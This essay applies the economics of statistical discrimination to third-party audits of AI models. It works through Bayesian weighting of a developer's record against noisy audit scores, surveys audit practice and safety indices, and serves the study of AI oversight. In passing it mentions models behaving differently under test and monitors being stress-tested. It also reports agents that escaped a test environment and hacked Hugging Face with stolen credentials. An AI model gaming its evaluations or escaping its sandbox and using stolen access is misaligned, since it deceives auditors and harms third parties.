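# Weighing a developer's track record against a noisy audit of its AI model

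## Statistical discrimination and the auditing of AI models

Statistical discrimination means judging an individual partly by the average of their group because information about the individual is imperfect. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers treat job applicants. It applies to any evaluator who has a fallible test and knows where the person or thing being tested comes from, including the outside auditors who now examine AI models.

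Two AI developers each submit a new model to the same auditor, and the two models get the same middling score. The first developer has released several models that behaved well, disclosed the problems it found and kept its safety commitments. The second has released models that misbehaved and made promises it later dropped. Should the auditor draw the same conclusion about both new models?

A perfect audit's score would equal the model's true safety, but real audits contain error. A middling score can come from a safe model that did badly on the particular test or from an unsafe model that did well on it, and the first explanation is more likely when the developer usually makes safe models. The auditor therefore starts with a prior, a belief about the model's safety before seeing the result. An obvious source for this prior is the developer's track record (how its earlier models behaved,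 what it disclosed, whether it kept its commitments). The audit result is a signal, a measurement that tends to rise and fall with the model's true safety without matching it exactly. A signal with little error has high precision and should change the auditor's belief a lot. The auditor combines the prior and the signal to form an updated belief, called the posterior.

Suppose safety is measured from 0 to 100, the first developer's past models have averaged 80, the second's have averaged 40, and a new model from each scores 60 on an audit. An auditor who weights the track record and the audit equally would estimate the first model's safety at 70 and the second's at 50. If the audit were flawless, both estimates would be 60, and if it were worthless, they would be 80 and 40. The right weight depends on how noisy the audit is compared with how much one developer's models vary from release to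 release.

### Origins in labour economics

The theory goes back to *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972), which begins with a traveller in a strange town who must choose between dinner at the hotel and dinner somewhere else. A traveller who always eats out without checking the options first discriminates against the hotel. The hotel would have been better on some nights, but the rule is still rational if finding out about restaurants takes enough time or money and the traveller believes the hotel is worse at least half the time.

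Phelps described an employer with the same problem. The employer gives each applicant a test whose score equals the applicant's real ability plus a random error, and also sees the applicant's race or sex. An employer who believes that black applicants are less qualified on average, perhaps because they grew up disadvantaged, will predict lower ability for a black applicant than for a white one with the same score. Phelps also considered a test that measures one group with more error than another. The employer gives less weight to that group's scores, so a high score raises its estimate of an applicant's ability less, and a low score lowers it less.

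Statistical discrimination does not require the employer to dislike anyone, unlike the discrimination in an older theory by the economist Gary Becker. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) summarises Becker's account, in which employers get some disutility from hiring black workers even though black and white workers are equally productive. A better test reduces statistical discrimination but does nothing about a distaste. An auditor who marks a model down because the company's founder is obnoxious is acting on taste. One who does so because the company's last three models had safety problems may be discriminating statistically. Phelps still wrote near the end of the article that discrimination is ["no less damaging to its victims for being statistical"].

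Economists often cite Kenneth Arrow's 1973 work on discrimination alongside Phelps's. Fang and Moro (2010) point out in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that the two proposed different sources of inequality. Phelps assumed a difference between groups without explaining it. In Arrow's model, the groups start out identical, but employers' low expectations of one group discourage its members from acquiring skills, which makes those expectations accurate.

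Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, objected that Phelps's model did not describe economic discrimination, which they defined as unequal pay for equal productivity and, for race or sex, measured by group averages. Suppose two groups are equally able on average but the test is noisier for one of them. High scorers in that group earn less than high scorers in the other, low scorers earn more, and the two effects cancel, so both groups earn the same average wage. Onuchic traces this result to a general property of rational belief, that the posterior averaged over all possible signals must equal the prior. Employers who pay each worker exactly what they expect the worker to produce therefore cannot underpay a whole group, provided their prior belief about the group's average was correct.

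Economists use two definitions of discrimination. Individual-level discrimination occurs when two people with the same test score get different treatment because they belong to different groups. Group-level discrimination occurs when two equally productive groups get different treatment on average. Phelps's model produces individual-level discrimination but, under its assumptions, never group-level discrimination.

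Aigner and Cain even held that when groups' averages really do differ, equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against the more productive group. But they also noticed that at every level of true ability, a worker from the lower-average group earns less than an equally able worker from the other group. They called this inequality "profoundly disturbing" and took some consolation in expecting it to shrink as employers learn more. The same inequality arises in the invented audit. If the two developers have identical models with a true safety of 60, the first developer's model will on average get a posterior of 70 and the second's will get 50, even though the auditor has made no mistake.

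Aigner and Cain also found two ways in which equally able groups can have different average outcomes. One is risk aversion. Employers who dislike uncertainty pay less for workers whose ability they cannot judge well, so the group with the noisier test earns less on average. Aigner and Cain doubted that this explained much, because the wage gaps of the time, perhaps 10 to 30 percent between workers with the same schooling, looked too large for it. The other is a hiring cut-off. In their extreme illustration, an employer hires only people whose expected ability is above the overall average, and the test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for black ones. Half of the white applicants get jobs but no black applicant does, although the groups are equally able, because a worthless test leaves the employer's estimate of every black applicant at the average.

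Auditing looks more like these exceptions than like the basic model. People who rely on audits presumably fear a dangerous model more than they value an unusually safe one, and deciding whether to release a model is closer to applying a cut-off than to setting a wage. A developer therefore can't count on audit errors averaging out across its models. Noisier audits keep more of its models out if the cut-off is above the developer's average, but let more through if it is below, including some that should have failed.

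### What a third-party audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition so far. It defines an audit as a process in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification here means checking whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the company that runs it. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones.

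By that standard there were hardly any audits when they wrote. They surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, that assessments were one-off, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that used non-public material. People usually use "audit" more loosely, to mean that an outside organisation examines a model, or the developer's case for the model's safety, and publishes a judgement.

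Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. The most prominent private evaluator of frontier models is METR, a nonprofit. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside those companies. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer.

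Access widened again in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. The company says it is letting outsiders in because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, across training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations, which is closer to an audit of the developer's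 tests than of a model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

The result of an AI audit is often a verdict on the developer's safety argument and seldom a score out of 100. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise the whole evaluation around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Such a verdict can be wrong, as a test score can, but its likely error is much harder to estimate.

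### Developers as groups, models as individuals

When the theory is applied to auditing instead of hiring, the model corresponds to the individual applicant, the developer to the group, and the audit to the test. The model's true safety corresponds to the applicant's ability, and the auditor's conclusion to the wage. The core of the theory still holds, in that a rational auditor will treat equal results from different developers differently when the audit is noisy and each developer's models resemble one another.

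The analogy fits poorly in some places. Phelps's employer used skin colour or sex as a stand-in for information it had not collected. Neither trait makes anyone good or bad at a job. A developer's identity is tied to the causes of a model's safety, because the developer picks the training data and methods and builds the safeguards. Some of what the auditor wants to know is also about the developer itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model, for instance on whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company for much the same reason. The developer's identity is therefore better evidence about a model than a demographic group is about a worker. The moral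 complaint is also weaker, since the company suffers for its own past conduct rather than for other people's, as the worker does.

A second difference has the opposite effect. Job applicants in Phelps's model do not write the test, and its errors are random, whereas developers supply much of the material that auditors work from. The evidence behind METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Whatever the auditor uses without checking it independently is developer assurance and is only as reliable as the developer, so the audit and the track record are no longer separate sources of information. Aigner and Cain could dismiss a test that marks one group down by a constant amount, because an employer can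 add the amount back, but an auditor who suspects that a developer's evidence is flattering rarely knows how much to subtract.

Developers also come back for further reviews, whereas the employer in the basic model meets each applicant once. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026, and its review of the research-automation argument followed in May. Each review adds to the developer's record, and a developer that expects another has a reason to care how the current one goes. But an auditor sees only a handful of models from any one developer, each built somewhat differently from the last, while an employer may see hundreds of applicants from a group.

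### Track record, reputation and wider categories

A developer's track record is what it has done, while its reputation is what an auditor or the public believes about it, and the two may not match. Phelps allowed for both, since an employer's belief about a group could come from the employer's own experience of hiring from it or from what people in the society think. Aigner and Cain insisted that the belief be correct on average, arguing that competitors would drive out employers who kept getting it wrong. It is far from clear that auditors face similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues describe a field in which a few developers take part voluntarily and evaluators depend on their goodwill for access, and sometimes for money. A mistaken reputation could last a long time in those conditions.

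An auditor also has to choose which group's record to use. Every developer belongs to wider categories, such as the companies of its country or the companies that publish their models' weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then copy and run). Onuchic notes that economic theories of discrimination explain almost nothing about which traits come to define a group, so they give an auditor little help with this choice. When a developer has a record of its own, that record is better evidence than a national average, because it reflects the people and methods likely to produce the next model, while the average mixes companies with quite different habits.

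Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models mostly outside their framework because auditors often don't face the same access problem with them and because the safeguards and governance differ. An auditor can therefore learn something from a policy of publishing weights about which tests are possible and which protections can survive release, but very little about whether the developer has kept its word. If a developer has no earlier releases, the auditor may have to base a prior on a broader category the developer belongs to, and should revise that prior quickly once there are results from the model itself.

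## How much weight an audit result deserves

The track record and the audit deserve equal weight only if they are equally good guides to the new model. Statisticians measure how far off each is likely to be with a variance, which is the average squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of an error in the original units. If an audit on a 100-point safety scale has an error variance of 144, its scores are typically off by about 12 points.

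### What the record leaves uncertain

When nobody has examined a developer, the auditor doesn't know the average safety of its models. K is the variance of the auditor's belief about that average. If developers typically differ from one another by about 10 points, K is 100.

True safety also varies among one developer's releases, and T is the variance. If T is 36, a model's true safety is typically about 6 points above or below its developer's average.

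Past models help the auditor estimate the developer's average safety, but the auditor has only evidence of each model's true safety, with error variance S, say 64. Each model may also have been better or worse than the developer's usual work, which adds variance T, here 36. An estimate of the developer's average from one past model therefore has an error variance of T + S, or 100.

When pieces of evidence are independent, their precisions add up. The auditor starts with a precision of 1/K, and each of n past models contributes another 1/(T + S). Dividing one by the total gives the variance that remains about the developer's average. The next model will itself differ from that average, so T has to go in a second time. The uncertainty about the next model, V, is

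V = T + 1 / (1/K + n/(T + S))

With four past models, the total precision is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, so the auditor's estimate of the developer's average has a variance of 20. Adding 36 gives V = 56. The auditor knows the average to within about 4.5 points but can predict the next model only to within about 7.5.

Medical statisticians do the same calculation when they use past trials to predict the result of a new one. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the standard formula, in which the variance for a new study is the variance between studies plus the squared standard error of their estimated average. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* gives an example with 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders find it harder to switch between tasks. The average difference was clearly above zero, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 0.55,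 but the interval for the true difference in a new study ran from −0.12 to 0.84, which includes zero. Similarly, an auditor can be sure that a developer's models are safe on average and still be unsure about the next one.

### Combining the record with the audit

An audit's error has a part that more testing reduces and a part that it doesn't. Let s be the sampling variance of one test item and m the number of items, so that sampling error contributes s/m. Let B be the variance of the systematic error, for instance from a model that behaves differently when tested. The audit's error variance is then

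E = B + s/m

Suppose the auditor's estimate puts a weight w on the record's prediction and 1 − w on the audit score. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is w²V + (1 − w)²E. It is smallest when

w = E / (E + V)

The weight on the record rises as the audit gets noisier and falls as the record gets less informative. The record should get more than half the weight exactly when the audit's error variance, E, is larger than V, the variance that remains after accounting for the record.

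*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of how economists adjust noisy estimates of the quality of schools, teachers and hospitals, shows that the same formula gives the most accurate straight-line prediction as long as the means and variances are right, even if the distributions aren't normal. If they are normal, no other prediction from the same evidence is more accurate on average.

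Now suppose two developers each have four past models, with K, T and S as above. The first developer's past models averaged 82.5 and the second's averaged 57.5. The auditor thinks the average across all developers is 70. Four models are not enough to determine a developer's average exactly, so the auditor's estimates of the two averages are a little closer to 70, at 80 and 60. Each developer then submits a new model, and both models score 70 on the audit.

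If E is 144, the record gets a weight of 144/200, or 72 percent. The auditor estimates the first model's safety at 77.2 and the second's at 62.8, a gap of 14.4 points between models with identical scores. If E is 36, the record's weight falls to 39 percent and the estimates are about 73.9 and 66.1, a gap of 7.8 points.

An audit that is less accurate than the record is still useful. With E at 144, combining the two reduces the variance from 56 to about 40. The auditor should move their estimate towards the score, but by less.

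The record's weight depends on how many models stand behind it:

| Past models | Variance left by the record (V) | Record's weight if E = 144 | Record's weight if E = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 51% | 21% |
| 1 | 86 | 63% | 30% |
| 4 | 56 | 72% | 39% |
| 12 | 44 | 77% | 45% |
| No limit | 36 | 80% | 50% |

With no past models, the formula reduces to V = K + T, and the "record" is only the auditor's belief about developers in general. An unknown developer's audit therefore counts for more. If the auditor expects a model from an unknown developer to score 70 and it scores 50 on the noisier audit, the score gets 49 percent of the weight and the estimate is 60.3. If four past models had led the auditor to expect the same 70, the score would get 28 percent and the estimate would be 64.4. The low score therefore lowers the estimate by almost 10 points for the unknown developer and by less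 than 6 for the established one. A score of 90 would raise each estimate by the same amount.

The first past model reduces V more than any later one. It cuts V from 136 to 86, which is half the reduction that an endless record could achieve.

### Kelley's formula

Psychologists had this rule long before economists applied it to hiring. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, attributes it to Truman Kelley and states it in terms of a test's reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the people taking the test:

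Estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

Aigner and Cain applied the same equation to employers and identified the weight on an applicant's test score as the test's reliability. For an AI audit, the reliability is V/(E + V), so the developer's record gets the remaining weight, E/(E + V).

Reliability in this sense depends on how much the things being measured vary, as well as on the test. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) proves that in trials run at many sites, the weight on a site's own estimate equals that estimate's reliability. The weight on the estimate divided by the weight on the overall mean equals the variance of the true effects divided by the error variance, so the same amount of error lowers reliability less when sites differ more. The equivalent ratio for an auditor is V/E. The same audit, with the same items and flaws,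 is therefore less reliable for telling a well-documented developer's next model from its usual ones than it is for a newcomer. An auditor can't look up one reliability figure for a benchmark and use it for every company.

Brennan was wary of the formula, partly because it gives a person a separate estimated true score for each group they belong to. An auditor faces the same problem when choosing between a developer's own record and the record of a wider category.

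Brennan also points out that the formula leaves rankings unchanged when everyone's score moves towards the same mean, but probably not when men's scores move towards the men's average and women's towards the women's. For the second developer's model to end up with the same estimate as the first's, its audit score has to be higher by the difference between the two expected values multiplied by E/V. That is 51 points when E is 144 and 13 when E is 36. A developer with a poor record can hardly make up for it by doing well on a noisy audit.

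Asking for a more precise audit helps a good model from a distrusted developer without requiring the auditor to ignore the developer's record. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) adapts Aigner and Cain's model to lending and shows that the gap between equally creditworthy applicants from two groups grows with the difference in group averages and with the uncertainty of the prediction. Its remedy, "affirmative information", is to collect more data on applicants from the group with the lower average. If the second developer's new model has a true safety of 70, the estimate will average 62.8 with the noisy audit and 66.1 with the more precise one.

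### Two floors

A longer record improves the prediction of the next model only up to a point. As n grows, the auditor's uncertainty about the developer's average shrinks towards zero, but V never falls below T. Jones, Ades and colleagues (2018), in *Use of a random effects meta‐analysis in the design and analysis*, warn against overlooking this in clinical trials, arguing that the average effect across past trials is generally not an appropriate prior for a new one. An auditor who treats a developer's well-established average as the next model's safety makes the same mistake.

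Clinical researchers express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of new observations that would be as informative as the old data. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a trial of a drug for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had given 513 patients a placebo, with response rates ranging from 12 to 37 percent. Because the trials differed so much, data from those 513 patients were only as informative as data from about 36 to 38 new ones.

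A developer's record also has an effective size, measured in test items. If each item on a safety test scores either 0 or 100 points and a model passes about half of them, the sampling variance per item is 2,500. The four-model record in the example is then worth 2,500/56, or about 45 items from a test with no systematic error. An unlimited record would be worth about 69. Running thousands of tests on each past model would not raise a record's worth above 69 items, because those tests would all be of other models.

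An audit's error variance can't fall below B, the variance of its systematic error, however many items it has. Suppose B is 44. An audit with 25 of these items has an error variance of 144, the noisier case in the example. With 100 items the error variance falls to 69, and with 1,000 to 46.5. To reach 36, the error variance of the more precise audit in the example, the auditor would have to reduce the systematic error.

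Against the four-model record, an audit with this systematic error needs 209 items before it gets the larger share of the weight. Against a record of 12 models, V is slightly less than 44 and no audit of this kind is long enough. Whenever B exceeds T, a sufficiently long record outweighs an audit of any length. The number of past models required is

n > (T + S) × (1/(B − T) − 1/K)

If B is only slightly above T, the result is less useful to an established developer than it sounds. With B at 40 instead of 44, the record needs 25 models, far more than the few comparable releases an auditor is likely to have. The result reverses when T exceeds B. If B were 20, an audit with 157 items would outweigh a record of any length, because the developer's inconsistency would be a bigger obstacle than the test's flaws.

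In the long run, the most important comparison is between the audit's systematic error and the variation from one of the developer's releases to the next, because neither shrinks when auditors and developers collect more data.

### When the rule misleads

The rule minimises average error, but an auditor may care more about the unusual cases. Using data from schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, Hull and Kolesár estimate that moving each school's measured effect on test scores towards the average cuts the mean squared error by 24 percent for elementary schools and 55 percent for middle schools. But they also prove that the adjustment makes the estimate worse for a school whose true quality is far enough from the average.

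In the audit example, with E at 144 and V at 56, "far enough" is 16 points. If the first developer, whose record predicts 80, releases a model with a true safety below 64, the audit score alone would be more accurate on average than the rule. For a model with a true safety of 50, the rule gives an average estimate of 71.6. Yet one of the main purposes of an audit is to catch an unusually dangerous model from a trusted developer. The auditor can't simply switch to the score in those cases, because identifying them would require knowing the true safety.

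When a score is very surprising, though, it is more sensible to conclude that something in the calculation is wrong than to accept the estimate. Suppose the first developer's model scores 20. The formula gives this score the same 28 percent weight as any other, and the estimate is 63.2. But if the variances are right, scores should typically land within about 14 points of the record's prediction, and this one is 60 points away. Perhaps the developer has changed how it builds models, or the audit has failed in a way the auditor did not allow for.

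An auditor can build this caution into the prior by treating T as uncertain. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2026) shows that uncertainty about the variation between studies gives the prior heavier tails, which leave more probability for extreme values. The prior then keeps its influence when the new data agree with it, but the data dominate when they conflict strongly with it. This is better than a fixed weight when the auditor has little experience of the developer.

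T is hard to estimate. Hull and Kolesár describe the basic method, which is to subtract the variance due to error from the variance of the observed results. If a developer's four past results have a variance of 100 and S is 64, the estimate of T is 36. But the variance of four results is itself very rough. If the true value is 100, chance alone will typically move it by about 80 in either direction, so the estimate of T could easily come out negative or several times too large. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends stating the uncertainty in such an estimate alongside any prediction, since a prediction interval does not convey it.

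If the developer has only one past model, the auditor can't learn anything about T from the developer's own record. Röver and Friede faced the equivalent problem in a trial for children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease, with observational data on 70 patients and only 20 patients in the trial itself. Their answer depended heavily on how much the two sources could plausibly differ. Under the main assumption, the 70 observational patients carried as much weight as 26 patients. Raising the assumed variation from little to a lot moved the upper end of the prior's 95 percent range from about 3 times its central value to 24 times. An auditor in this position has to borrow an estimate of T from other developers and should check whether the conclusion still holds with a larger one.

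### The argument for letting the record dominate

The case for trusting a developer's record over an audit of its new model has five premises:

1. The developer's record predicts the safety of its next model.
2. The audit's error variance is larger than the variance the record leaves.
3. The errors in the record and the audit are independent.
4. The auditor's beliefs about the developer and about the variances are accurate.
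5. The developer does not exploit the auditor's reliance on its record.

If all five hold, the auditor's estimate should lie closer to the record's prediction than to the audit score.

The record is predictive only if the new model is comparable to the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* describes as expecting the cases to be similar but having no basis for saying in advance which will be higher or lower. An auditor who knows that the new model is far more capable, or that the developer has replaced its safety team, has such a basis and should adjust the prediction or use a larger T. The record also has to distinguish this developer from others. If K is close to zero, all developers have nearly the same average, and the auditor can predict the next model about equally well without knowing who made it. The prior might still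 outweigh the audit, but it would reflect developers in general rather than this developer's record.

The weights depend only on the ratio of E to V. If both were ten times larger, at 1,440 and 560, the record would still get 72 percent of the weight, but the combined estimate would typically miss by 20 points. The record would still be more accurate than the audit, but both would be poor evidence. Whether the estimate is good enough to support a release depends on the consequences of being wrong.

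The assumption that the record's and the audit's errors are independent is the one most likely to fail unnoticed. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both the record and the audit rely on the developer's own account of its safeguards. With E at 144 and V at 56, adding the audit to the record reduces the variance from 56 only to about 55, compared with 40 if the errors were independent. The audit would seem to confirm the record while adding almost no information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For example, four equally noisy reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as 1.6 independent reports.

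Correlation between the two errors doesn't change which source deserves more weight, as long as the auditor has the variances right. But if the record consists of past audits that shared the same systematic error, the auditor will have V wrong. Each past audit measured the developer's average plus a common distortion, and more audits will not separate the two. In the example with B at 44, the lowest value V can reach rises from 36 to about 67. A long enough audit now outweighs any such record, the opposite of the earlier result. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* quotes the statistician David Cox, who wrote that assuming systematic errors to be independent with a mean of zero "deserves extreme caution". To outweigh an audit with this error, a record needs other kinds of evidence, such as how the developer's models behaved after release.

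The auditor's beliefs matter more as the audit gets worse. *Degrees of Devaluation* (Mishra, 2026) uses the same weighting formula to study Indian graduates' wages. In its model, when employers think less of degrees in general, this most hurts the graduates they know least about individually. A mistaken reputation has the same effect. If the auditor's expectation for a developer is 10 points too high, the final estimate will be 7.2 points too high when E is 144 and 3.9 points too high when E is 36. So an unjustified reputation does the most damage when the auditor has the strongest reason to rely on it. Aigner and Cain noted that employers could in principle check their predictions against workers' later performance. An auditor could likewise compare old estimates with the models' later behaviour, though a handful of releases gives only a weak check.

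The last premise is that developers won't respond to the incentives the formula creates. The formula treats T as a fact about how the developer works, but a developer that knows the formula can choose to make its next model unlike its earlier ones. When the record gets 72 percent of the weight, a developer that lets its new model's true safety slip by 10 points can expect the auditor's estimate to fall by only 2.8 points. The record will eventually reflect the bad release, but the developer gets the savings now.

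## What a developer's track record says about its next model

A developer's record deserves weight only if it helps predict what its next model will be like. The record includes how earlier models behaved, which incidents occurred and how the developer reported them, which commitments it kept, and how much it let outsiders see. Some of this is evidence about the next model's safety, while the rest mainly shows whether an auditor can believe what the developer says.

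### Safety and honesty

The behaviour of earlier models is the most direct evidence about safety. Incidents are also evidence about safety, and how a developer reports them is evidence about its honesty. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI revealed in July that a large group of its agents had got out of a test environment and, with stolen login details, hacked Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, to get information for a task. The break-in is evidence about OpenAI's agents and test environments, however the company reported it. The report is weaker evidence about the company's honesty than it looks, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. Incident counts can mislead, because a developer with more users or better monitoring will have more to report.

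A developer's promise to test every model before release is relevant to the next model's safety if the developer keeps it. Publishing the results, as promised, and being open to outsiders mostly affect what an auditor will know. METR lists an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and attempts to defeat both companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. This kind of access makes the rest of a developer's record more believable, whether good or bad.

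An honest developer can still build a dangerous model. Evidence of honesty should therefore change how much error the auditor assumes in whatever the developer supplies, but have much less effect on how safe the auditor expects the model to be.

### What the company indices measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

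| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing | Overall grade in the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | D | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | D- | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | not graded |

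Only the current harms domain mainly covers outcomes, such as safety benchmark scores and documented incidents, and even it includes watermarking and military contracts. The other five domains cover the company's testing, policies, research, governance and disclosure, so an auditor who uses the overall score as a prior is mostly using evidence about how the company is run.

The grades are fairly stable. None of the eight companies graded in both editions moved by more than one letter, although xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. But the editions are only about seven months apart and most of the panel stayed the same, so this stability doesn't show that a grade predicts how a company's next model will behave.

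Companies that share more information also tend to do better on current harms. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.8. Openness may be a sign of safety, but panel members may also form a general impression of each company that affects every grade they give.

A test of the models gives a partial check on the index grades. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research group FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The grades fit the results for every developer except Google, whose overall score is close to OpenAI's and three times xAI's. Four models are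 far too few to show how well the grades predict, but an auditor who had relied on Google's grade would have been badly wrong about Gemini's safeguards.

### Promises kept and broken

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that 15 of them had made in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the others, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them got zero.

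A company got a zero on an indicator whenever the researchers couldn't find enough public documentation, so the companies didn't necessarily break 46 percent of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards against theft by its own staff. Some signatories also mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

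A promise to publish something is easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that the other eight included all three Chinese signatories. So this promise was easy to keep, and about 60 percent of the companies had kept it by 2025.

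Even a published framework may not constrain the next model much, because its commitments are often so vague that a company can hardly break them. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

Counting broken promises also favours companies that make few or none. Ratings that reward firm commitments can have the opposite bias. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management group SaferAI, told TIME that Google scored comparatively low in his group's ratings, despite some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings left out some of the company's safety work.

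People also disagree about whether a company has kept its word. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, the usual report on a model's safety tests, critics said it appeared to have broken several pledges. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) includes the company's answer that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. An auditor could accept that the testing took place and still give the company a lower rating for openness.

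### When a low score means silence

The scorecard AI Lab Watch (2025) shows how far a rating can differ from what its author believes. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in 2024, and it initially rated Google poorly for security. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* wrote that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but said that objective criteria based on public information could hardly capture it. By July 2025, Google had the highest score of seven companies on preparing for extreme security, at only 5 percent. Anthropic had 3 percent and the other five had zero.

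Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, has described a dilemma behind such ratings. If an assessor scores an undisclosed practice with a best guess, a company doing worse than that guess is better off keeping quiet. If the assessor treats silence as failure, companies have a reason to disclose more, but outsiders can no longer take the score at face value. Employees who know the company's actual practices can also dismiss the score, and some people at Google DeepMind found AI Lab Watch less credible because of the security rating.

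An auditor forming a prior needs the best guess, and the likelihood ratio shows how much a company's silence should change it. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 90 percent of companies with bad security say nothing about it, and so do 60 percent of companies with good security. The ratio is then 1.5, and an auditor who thought bad security was as likely as good should raise the probability of bad security from 50 percent to 60. Recording a zero for silence would be a huge overreaction.

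Scoring silence as zero makes sense when an index measures disclosure. In the Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for instance, the transparency index gives Google no point for its sources of new human-generated data because the company withholds them, citing safety and security. That zero is correct as a measure of transparency, but it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate of safety.

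The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar limit, saying it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, so a company that lied convincingly could get a better grade than one that stayed silent.

### How a record goes stale

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They expect governance and safety culture to change more slowly, so a developer's reporting habits may remain informative for longer than the test results for one model.

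A developer's track record is weakest as evidence when its next model is much more capable than its earlier ones. Companies used to argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four of them later said that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. They now argue that these models are safe because classifiers block harmful outputs and security stops extremists from stealing the model. A long series of models too weak to help anyone build a bioweapon provides almost no evidence about whether those defences work, so a famous developer may have no more of a relevant record than a newcomer.

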